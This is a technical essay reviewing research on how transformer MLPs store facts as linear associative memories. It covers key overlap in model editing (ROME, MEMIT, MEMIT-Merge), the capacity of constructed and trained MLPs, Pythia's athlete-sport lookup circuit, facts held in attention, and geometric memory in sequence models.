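An edit about Michael Jordan also affects Kobe Bryant if their keys overlap, and the edit reaches paraphrases through the same kind of overlap. Abdulla and colleagues make this point about correlation-matrix memories, where storing or deleting a pair changes the output for every other key in proportion to the overlap. We want that change for paraphrases but not for neighbours such as Bryant. Edits can therefore generalise without side effects only if the keys for paraphrases are reliably closer to the edited key than the keys for neighbours are.

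Abdulla and colleagues tested deletion with their artificial topic-based keys, storing 1,024 pairs with keys of 1,024 entries. Deleting a pair changed the output for the median remaining key by 1.8% and the output for the most similar key by an average of 16.1%. Subtracting the mean key, which removes what all keys have in common, reduced the median change to 1.2% but did not protect the most similar key, for which the average change rose to 18.4%. At this load, no deletion changed which value scored highest for any remaining key, so top-1 retrieval was unaffected.

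### Subjects at the start of a text

The worst failures come from a change of position. For a few facts in CounterFact, a single ROME edit can ruin a model. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) investigated this in three models, measuring the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 68.8 before editing. The worst of 1,000 ordinary edits raised it to 74.3, and the worst of the harmful edits raised it to 26,085.

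They then split ROME's update into its numerator, (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, and its denominator, k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, and compared their average sizes:

| Model | Numerator, ordinary edits | Numerator, harmful edits | Denominator, ordinary edits | Denominator, harmful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 79.91 | 168.55 | 9.60 | 0.04 |
| GPT-J | 88.69 | 140.27 | 12.78 | 0.04 |
| Llama-2-7B | 16.52 | 4.57 | 2.63 | 0.01 |

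The numerators are of ordinary size, but the denominators are 240 to 320 times too small, which makes the updates enormous.

The denominator should be the whitened overlap of a key with itself, which is always positive. ROME's original code instead used the overlap between two versions of the subject's key, one averaged over random prefixes and one computed without a prefix. This mattered little for most subjects, but in the harmful cases the two versions were almost entirely different.

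In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all of these subjects were single tokens at the start of the prompt. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, and its activations differ sharply from those of later tokens. In the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, the keys of first tokens lay an average of 0.58 from their common centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. A one-token subject at the start of a text therefore seems to fail both conditions, because its key is unlike the one it has elsewhere and lies close to the keys of other subjects in the same position.

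Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B put a special marker at the start of every text, so the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models also collapsed on the facts that had made GPT-2 XL and GPT-J collapse. Llama-2-7B also had 21 harmful cases of its own, out of 21,919, in which the subject ended in a full stop, and the researchers did not find out why these were harmful.

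Using the average key throughout the formula prevents the collapse. The highest perplexity among the formerly harmful edits to GPT-2 XL was 70.7. But most of the edits failed, with success rates of 5% in GPT-2 XL and 31% in GPT-J, because the test prompts still began with the subject. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of the test prompts, both rates rose to 100%. The matrix had stored the new fact under a key that the subject does not produce at the start of a text.

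### Many facts under one key

Perfectly stable keys would cause a different problem. If the key identifies only the subject, all facts about John Smith have the same key, and the matrix can return only one value for it. Suppose an editor chooses a separate value for each of m new facts about him. The squared error

‖Wk − v₁‖² + ‖Wk − v₂‖² + … + ‖Wk − vₘ‖²

is smallest when Wk is the average of the m values. With two facts, each value counts for half, and with 100 facts each counts for a hundredth.

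Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, tested this with 100 made-up facts. In one version they were all about John Smith. In the other, each fact had a different subject, but the relations and objects were the same. MEMIT handled different subjects almost perfectly. With John Smith, its success rate dropped sharply with only two facts at a time and was below 50% with ten. MEMIT-Merge, their remedy, searches for a single value that makes the model give all the new answers about a subject. The success rates for 100 facts at once, in per cent, were:

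| Model | MEMIT, 100 subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 30 | 55 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 27 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 31 | 67 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 38 | 71 |

MEMIT's failure supports the claim that the key identifies the subject, because the values can conflict only if the keys collide. MEMIT-Merge's improvement also fits the linear-memory model, in which one value carries many attributes. A hundred new attributes seem to be too many for one value, at least for a value found by this search.

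A subject's key is identical across prompts only if the subject comes first, as in "John Smith's father is". With prompts such as "The name of the father of John Smith is", Dong and colleagues found an average distance of 10.5 between keys for the same subject in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 26.2 between keys for different subjects. If all keys have about the same length and those for different subjects are nearly orthogonal, this corresponds to a cosine of about 0.84 between keys for the same subject, close to what Liu and colleagues measured in larger models. MEMIT succeeded more often when keys for the same subject were further apart. Some variation in a subject's key therefore makes it easier to store several facts about that subject, but harder to recall each fact from a different prompt.

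CounterFact was unlikely to reveal this conflict, because it has only 1.1 facts per subject on average. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with 4,503 subjects and an average of 4.9 facts about each, and used it to test ROME, MEMIT and a related method on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. The first edit in a sequence did much worse when the last edit was about the same subject than when it was about a different one. We should expect this in a linear memory, because if two edits have the same key, the later one replaces the whole value, and the earlier fact survives only if the new value happens to preserve it.

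Merged values are also less tolerant of unstable keys. Liu and colleagues added random noise to new values in Qwen2.5-7B and measured how much noise it took before the model stopped reliably giving the new answer. The limit was 92.9 for a value that encoded one fact but only 23.3 for one that encoded several. Changing the form of the prompt shifted the output by 26.1 on average, which exceeds the limit for merged values. The comparison is rough, because a weaker overlap reduces the edit in one particular direction and random noise does not. But it is consistent with MEMIT-Merge's success rates of 99.2% on statements and only 75.5% on questions with instructions.

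One solution is to include the relation in the key. Abdulla and colleagues do this in TANSAR, a separate memory attached to a language model, which computes keys from phrases such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". Different facts about the tower then have different keys, but an outdated answer and its replacement still have nearly the same key. In a simulated test with about 3,450 stored facts, the researchers tried a modern Hopfield network, which uses a nonlinear function to concentrate recall on the closest keys. When they left outdated facts in the memory, 22% to 24% of the network's answers contradicted an edit, with settings that otherwise recalled facts well. Once they deleted the outdated facts, it answered every question correctly. Conflicts over a shared key can therefore also occur with nonlinear recall.

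### Facts in reverse

Using the subject as the key also explains why, as Meng and colleagues noted, changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. Suppose ROME changes the Space Needle's stored location to Paris. The prompt "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" produces the key for Seattle, which probably overlaps very little with the key for the Space Needle, so the edit hardly changes the output.

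A correlation-matrix memory can, in principle, run backwards. Multiplying its transpose by a stored value gives

Mᵀvⱼ = ‖vⱼ‖² kⱼ + Σ (vᵢ · vⱼ) kᵢ, summing over all i other than j

which is the original key plus interference from similar values. But a transformer does not multiply by the transpose of its output matrix when it predicts text. Even if it did, the result would be a list of hidden activations, which later layers could not read as a name. One-way storage is therefore what the linear-memory model predicts, though any other mechanism that looks up attributes by subject, including one based on individual neurons, would predict it too.

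## Test where trained MLPs depart from a linear memory

An MLP's output matrix is linear in the hidden activations however it is trained, so no experiment will find a departure from a linear memory there. But a nonlinear first layer produces those activations, which serve as the memory's keys, and the two layers are trained together. The MLP can therefore compute functions of its input that no linear map can, and part of what it has learned may lie in how it forms the keys.

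### What the first layer adds

Suppose a model has to pick out basketball players by name, and the running state is the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. A team at Google DeepMind uses this case to explain why a linear map fails. For any linear map f,

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

because both sides add up the same four vectors. If f gives high basketball scores to the two real players, it must also give a high score to at least one of the invented names.

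Multiplying entries together solves the problem. Let the first entry of a key be +1 for Michael and −1 for Tim, and the second +1 for Jordan and −1 for Duncan. Then add a constant and the product of the two entries:

| Name | Original key | Expanded key |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Tim Duncan | (−1, −1) | (1, −1, −1, 1) |
| Michael Duncan | (1, −1) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
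| Tim Jordan | (−1, 1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

The last entry is +1 for the players and −1 for the invented names. The four expanded keys are also orthogonal, so a plain sum of outer products recalls any four values exactly. The original keys allowed at most two arbitrary values.

The classical theory had a general version of this by 1975. It used the pseudoinverse to find the polynomial of a chosen degree that maps keys to values with the smallest squared error. Such polynomials can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, but they need many parameters. A key with 1,600 entries has 1,280,800 products of two entries (counting squares), and an output matrix for all of them would have about 2 billion entries, more than the total number of parameters in GPT-2 XL. An MLP uses far fewer nonlinear functions of its input, 6,400 per layer in GPT-2 XL, which are learned in training.

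A single neuron can respond to a combination of a subject and a relation. The construction in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* does this by squaring each neuron's input. If a neuron's weights are the sum of a subject vector and a relation vector, both of length one and at right angles to each other, its input is 2 when both are present and 1 when only one is. Squaring turns these into 4 and 1. The construction also gives separate neurons to each direction of a fact, so it can recover the subject from the relation and the answer. A transformer could therefore recall facts in reverse with extra neurons.

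### Capacity grows with the hidden layer

Nichani and colleagues show that, ignoring logarithms, an MLP with a nonlinear first layer and m hidden neurons holds roughly md pairs, compared with d² for a linear map on its d inputs. Since the MLP's two matrices have 2md entries, its capacity stays nearly proportional to its number of parameters, and widening the hidden layer raises capacity without lengthening the running state.

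In outline, they draw the first matrix at random and build the second as a sum of outer products, with hidden activations that a polynomial has transformed. For an input x, the output is then approximately

Σᵢ vᵢ (xᵢ · x)ᵏ

where the xᵢ are the stored inputs and k is a whole number. This is a kernel memory, and raising the inner products to a power suppresses interference. Two random unit vectors with 1,600 entries typically overlap by about 0.025, and the square of that is about 0.0006. A higher power needs a wider hidden layer to approximate it, and k can be only about log m / log d. (The full proof replaces this outline with a technically different version, in which training adjusts the first matrix slightly.) Their experiments agree with the theory. In MLPs trained to at least 99% accuracy, md had to grow in proportion to n log n.

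For GPT-2 XL, where m = 4d, the gain over a d × d matrix is only about a factor of four, which is also what the linear-memory model predicts for keys with m entries. The result rules out a linear memory on the running state, but not one on these keys. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and its first layer is essentially random, so it leaves open how much a trained first layer contributes.

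### An MLP built without training

Garcia and colleagues get closer to that question by building fact-storing MLPs from formulas and comparing them with trained ones. Their basic construction is a gated MLP without a separate activation function:

MLP(x) = B((Ax) ⊙ (Gx))

A and G are random matrices, and each hidden neuron multiplies two random projections of the input. The hidden activations serve as keys, and B is the sum of the outer products of the values and these keys. On average, the inner product of two keys is the square of the inner product of their inputs, with a random error of about 1/√m, where m is the number of hidden neurons. With input dimension d = 1,600 and m = 6,400, the error is about 0.0125, much larger than the typical squared inner product of 0.0006. The hidden activations therefore behave like random keys with m entries, and would do so until m approached d², or 2.56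 million.

To find the capacity, Garcia and colleagues calculate the margin, the correct value's score minus a competitor's. Let K(i, t) be the overlap of the hidden keys for facts i and t. The margin of fact i over competitor j is

(vᵢ − vⱼ) · vᵢ K(i, i) + Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ) · vₜ K(t, i), summing over all t other than i

The first term is the signal and the second is the crosstalk. If inputs and values point in random directions, the smallest margin among F facts is at least

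1 − c √(F log F / (md))

for some constant c. It stays positive as long as md exceeds c² F log F, so the MLP can store F facts with a number of parameters proportional to F log F.

No design can use far fewer parameters. F keys with F possible values each allow F^F sets of facts, while W parameters of b bits each have only 2^(bW) settings, so storing any set requires W ≥ F log₂F / b. In the earlier book–author experiment, choosing one of 16,384 authors takes 14 bits, so the complete list takes 229,376 bits. The trained MLP that recalled it had 393,216 parameters, or about 1.7 parameters per bit. The proof for the constructed MLP is slightly less tight than the parameter count suggests, because its guarantee requires each parameter's precision to grow with log d.

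An MLP inside a transformer needs more than a barely positive margin, because attention delivers an imperfect version of the stored input, which gets worse with more distracting tokens. When Garcia and colleagues inserted MLPs into a transformer block, the transformer's accuracy stayed below the MLP's own accuracy until the margin was well above zero. Accuracy also depended on the training objective. An MLP trained with cross-entropy classified every book correctly by itself, but the transformer containing it reached only about 90%. An MLP of the same size trained on squared error worked almost perfectly inside the transformer. Matching the whole value vector, as a least-squares memory does, can evidently make recall more robust, although language models are trained with cross-entropy.

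### The cost of crowded keys and values

Real inputs and values do not point in random directions. For arbitrary ones, Garcia and colleagues multiply the required number of parameters by

(P_key P_val P_align / S)²

P_key measures how much the most crowded key overlaps with the others, compared with random keys, and P_val does the same for values. P_align is large when the facts a query activates are also the ones whose values affect the comparison most. S is the signal strength. Because of the square, doubling P_key quadruples the number of parameters needed.

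Multiplying by C⁻¹ also helps here. Garcia and colleagues prove that, for a fixed average overlap of keys with themselves, this correction gives the smallest possible sum of squared overlaps. This limits overall crowding but doesn't guarantee an improvement for the worst key.

The alignment penalty is probably too large for facts about similar subjects, because it depends on the size of the alignment but not its sign. If similar keys have similar values, many crosstalk terms are positive and raise the correct value's score above an unrelated competitor's. EAMET exploited a related effect.

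Garcia and colleagues also tried the construction on vectors from a real model. They ran Wikipedia text through Qwen3-0.6B and recorded the inputs and outputs of the MLP in layer 14 of 28. The number of parameters a constructed MLP needed to store up to 16,384 of these pairs with 98% recall still grew as F log F. This is good evidence that the scaling holds even when the vectors are uneven. It is weaker evidence about how Qwen stores facts, because the pairs came from arbitrary tokens and the values were already the outputs of an MLP of the same general kind.

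### What the gap to trained MLPs means

Garcia and colleagues also designed a better construction that adapts to the data. It starts from random A and G, fits G by least squares, then A, and then computes B as a least-squares memory for the new keys. They looked for the smallest hidden layer that stored every fact, with inputs of 64 to 128 entries. The adaptive construction needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent. It needed 4 to 8 times as many when inputs and values were unevenly spread, and at most 3 times as many inside a transformer block. Nichani and colleagues' construction needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the adaptive one.

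A trained MLP also uses linear recall, since its output is linear in its hidden activations and, by the equivalence theorem, it is exactly a kernel memory of its own outputs. The gap must therefore come from the keys and output matrix learned in training.

The output matrix could account for much of it. For random keys, a sum of outer products needs up to four times as many entries as the best matrix for top-1 retrieval, and least squares barely improves on the sum when there are many keys per dimension. If the same held for trained MLPs, better keys would have to account for the remaining factor of 1.5 to 2.5. This estimate is rough because the factor of four applies to very large memories and the experiments were small.

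The book–author experiment suggests the same thing. Its trained MLP also minimised squared error, and it needed 512 hidden neurons where the constructed one needed 1,024, only a twofold difference. However, this experiment used different inputs and required near-perfect rather than perfect recall. Two more runs would separate the explanations. One would refit the output matrix by least squares on a trained MLP's keys, and the other would train only the output matrix on random keys.

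The linear-memory model is most likely to fail here in its assumption that training reaches the least-squares optimum. We have no reason to expect a matrix trained to rank the right value first to equal VK⁺ for the values we would choose as targets.

### How Pythia looks up an athlete's sport

These MLPs were small and stored known lists. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to find out how a language model, Pythia 2.8B, looks up facts. They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, keeping only those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

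The Google DeepMind team first removed as much of the network as possible. Counting layers from zero, attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the parts of the name at its last token. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then turn this combination into a state from which a linear function can read the sport, and attention heads in later layers do the reading. When the researchers replaced everything from layer 16 on with a linear readout based on the weights of one head in that layer, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. When they also removed attention from layer 2 on and read the sport after layer 6, accuracy was still 85%.

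Much of this fits the linear-memory model. The subject's last token comes to encode the attribute, and later attention layers extract it linearly. The sport was also nearly as easy to read when the prompt contained only the athlete's name, so the lookup hardly depends on the preceding text.

The trouble is that the lookup has no single location. Accuracy rose gradually over many layers, and the researchers could have ended their simplified lookup almost anywhere from layer 4 to layer 15. MEMIT allows for several layers, each adding part of the value, but in Pythia the layers also depend on each other. When Google DeepMind's researchers replaced what one MLP passed to a later one with its average, performance dropped significantly, especially for signals from layer 2. (This test would also do damage if layer 2 only rescaled the name in a way that later layers expect.)

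A second test measured where the combination of first name and surname takes place. For a neuron with activation a, they calculated

a(Michael Jordan) − a(Michael, other surname) − a(other first name, Jordan) + a(neither)

using averages for the last three terms. The result is zero if the neuron adds up separate contributions from the two names, and positive if it responds to the combination. For neurons that directly affect the sport readout, the neuron's own nonlinearity typically produced only about 23% of the effect. The rest was already in its input, so earlier MLPs had done most of the work of combining the names. The measurement involved many subjective choices, but the researchers found the result robust to them.

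A defender of the linear-memory model can describe this as a chain of memories, in which each output matrix is linear in its own keys and each layer computes its keys partly from values recalled by earlier layers. I think this defence works, but it means that a key in layer 5 contains part of the answer as well as the subject's identity, and that an edit in layer 3 changes the keys of every later layer. The derivation of MEMIT, however, assumes that the keys stay fixed.

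The results for individual neurons were mixed. One neuron in layer 5 was more active for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen athlete from another sport 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to unrelated text, such as "External" in "External Links".

The team also tested nine facts about Michael Jordan and found that the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly different from those that mattered for another. This counts against the idea that one set of neurons detects Jordan and outputs everything about him at once. It is consistent with a linear memory, in which each column of the output matrix can contribute to one attribute and hardly at all to another.

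### Random keys or learned keys

Nanda and colleagues found the "hash and lookup" hypothesis most useful. Under this hypothesis, early MLPs scramble each name into a vector nearly orthogonal to those for other names, even names that share a word, and later MLPs map the scrambled vectors to facts. This is close to a linear memory with random keys, and a random first layer should be able to do the scrambling.

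The results contradicted the strong version of the hypothesis, in which the first layers scramble names without regard to which are real. If that were true, a linear classifier should not be able to identify an athlete's sport until the lookup began, but its accuracy improved fairly smoothly from the start. MLP outputs were also longer for known names than for unknown ones, so even early layers had learned something about particular athletes. A weaker version, in which the first layers mostly scramble names but also store some information about the sport, remains possible, largely because it is hard to refute.

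This is easy to get wrong. In one experiment, the researchers removed from each athlete's state everything in the span of the other athletes' states, and the baseball neuron still did slightly better than chance. That seemed to show that the neuron used information unique to each athlete. They later realised that some shared information can survive the removal. If every state contains a shared "baseball" direction plus noise, the other 1,500 states may not capture that direction completely.

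Learned keys are less of a problem for the linear-memory model than for the capacity theorems, because the model needs stable keys that distinguish subjects, whether or not they are random. This may also explain why Garcia and colleagues' trained MLPs outperformed versions with partly adapted keys.

### Replacing an MLP with a linear map

If a linear map on the running state could replace an MLP, we could leave the hidden layer out of our model and treat the state itself as the key. The equation for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan tests this directly, because a linear map must satisfy it whenever its input is the sum of the two name vectors. In Pythia, the outputs of most of the MLPs involved in the lookup were 60% to 70% of the way from satisfying the equation to breaking it completely.

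Only the MLP in layer 2 gives a clean test, because its input in the simplified circuit is exactly a sum of name vectors. It broke the relation slightly less than the others. The later MLPs receive an input that is already partly nonlinear, so even a linear layer would break the relation there. The running state's violation of the relation rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6, since the state keeps the original sum and adds each MLP's output to it.

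These percentages make it unlikely that the lookup is linear in the names. This is a reason to use the hidden activations as keys, as ROME does. It also means that W_fc helps choose the right output for Michael Jordan, so an analysis of the output matrix alone will miss part of the lookup. The percentages do not measure how much of an MLP's output the best linear map would reproduce, or how much worse the model's answers would be if that map replaced the MLP.

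### Facts stored in attention

Some facts may not be stored in an MLP. Nichani and colleagues prove that a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP can answer every question in an artificial recall task. Each prompt contains a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens, and the model has to give the matching answer. This is possible if the number of attention parameters is roughly proportional to the number of facts and the embeddings have enough dimensions. If the model also has an MLP, either the attention layer or the MLP can store the facts.

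Garcia and colleagues saw signs of this. In one test, they trained attention around an MLP that stored one list of facts, then swapped in an MLP that stored a different list and tested the model on the new list. Attention could not help by memorising the answers, because they had changed. When they tested models on the original list, the models stored roughly two to eight times as many facts for the same number of MLP parameters. Part of this difference may be because the swap test also froze some attention matrices and required 100% accuracy instead of 99%.

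Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, studied a one-layer transformer without an MLP. Attention gathered information from the context, and its value matrix worked as the associative memory. They also showed that context can easily mislead larger models. GPT-2 completed "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but with "Chicago" when the prompt first included the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago". Llama-7B made the same mistake when the prompt repeated that sentence several times.

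The false answer could occur even if the subject has one stable key. The MLP may still recall Paris at the last token of the tower's name while attention at the end of the prompt adds a stronger contribution from "Chicago". Checking the value recalled at the subject's last token would distinguish this case from an unstable key.

*Summing Up the Facts* describes recall in general as a sum of several independent mechanisms that each add to the correct answer's score. This description fits Geva, Bastings and colleagues' finding that attention heads encode links between subjects and attributes.

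The value and output matrices of an attention head also multiply a vector and add the result to the running state. With the attention weights held fixed, they can be read as another linear associative memory, with the running state as the key. The mathematics still applies, but the claim that a particular MLP's output matrix holds a fact becomes hard to maintain if attention can hold the same fact, because removing it from the MLP might leave the model's answer unchanged.

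### When memorising pairs creates a map

A linear memory that stores pairs separately contains no information about how entities that never occurred together are related. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) found that trained networks often do contain this information, and they call this a geometric memory.

The researchers used a graph in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one root. They trained a transformer on the individual links and, for 75% of the paths, on the harder task of naming the first node after the root when given the node at the far end. For the remaining paths, they trained it only on the links. If the model stored the links as a table, it would have to look up each predecessor in turn, up to ten times, without writing down any intermediate step. The researchers argue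 that learning to chain so many lookups from the final answer alone should be extremely hard, because training doesn't reward a partly correct chain. Yet on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, transformers answered well above chance and in some cases perfectly.

The models could do the task because training had moved the embeddings of nodes on the same path close together, so a model only needed to find the first node most similar to the one it was given. When the researchers froze the embeddings at their random starting values, the models failed.

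Two small chains, A–B–C and D–E–F, show how links alone can create this structure. Their matrix has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. The strongest eigenvector of the first chain is (0.5, 0.71, 0.5), with eigenvalue 1.41. If a memory keeps only the strongest eigenvector of each chain, the score of A with B is 1.41 × 0.5 × 0.71 = 0.5, the score of A with C is 1.41 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the score of A with any node of the other chain is 0. The memory connects A with C, although training never presented them together. If C is a false answer to a question about A, this effect causes errors.

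Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several obvious reasons why a network might prefer such a memory:

- The geometry appeared even when they trained only on links, so practice at finding paths did not cause it.
- On small graphs, the same architecture could store every link with frozen embeddings and one trainable layer, so lack of room did not force it either.
- A table of links formed within two steps of gradient descent on a small graph, whereas the geometry took about a hundred, so the table was easier to find.
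- For sparse graphs like these, the table was at most twice as complex as the geometry.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that training a simpler two-layer network gradually removes the weaker eigenvectors, even without a limit on size. It is still unknown why deeper networks do something similar. The geometry was less orderly in transformers than in the two-layer network, and the researchers conjecture that transformers combine this geometry with some pair-by-pair storage.

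This is the most direct challenge to the idea that facts are independent entries. It also shows that training may store part of a fact in the embeddings, before any MLP processes them. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* mentions a construction by Ravfogel and colleagues whose required size grows only logarithmically with the number of subjects. By the counting argument above, so few parameters of fixed precision cannot hold that many arbitrary facts. The information would have to be elsewhere, and the embeddings are an obvious candidate.

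Noroozizadeh and colleagues, however, consider the associative view sufficient for disjoint facts and think the geometric one is needed only when facts depend on each other. Many facts of the kind ROME edits, such as an athlete's sport, are largely independent of one another. A linear memory can also use structured keys. If related entities have similar keys and values, least squares will pass some of one entity's value on to the other, and the output matrix is still a linear memory.

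The geometry would matter more for editing. Changing one link by moving A's embedding would also change A's score with C, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that such dependencies make facts harder to edit. Editing an output matrix leaves the embeddings unchanged, so the edit might store the new link while the old geometry still favoured the previous answer.

It is unclear how far this applies to people and places in real text. Every node in these graphs had its own token, and training could move that token's embedding freely. Both tokens in Michael Jordan's name also appear in many other people's names, so the token embeddings cannot hold his position on such a map. A geometry for people would have to form after attention has combined the tokens, for instance in the states that Pythia's early MLPs produce. Researchers could look for it there by checking whether the states for teammates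 who never appear in the same text are still similar.
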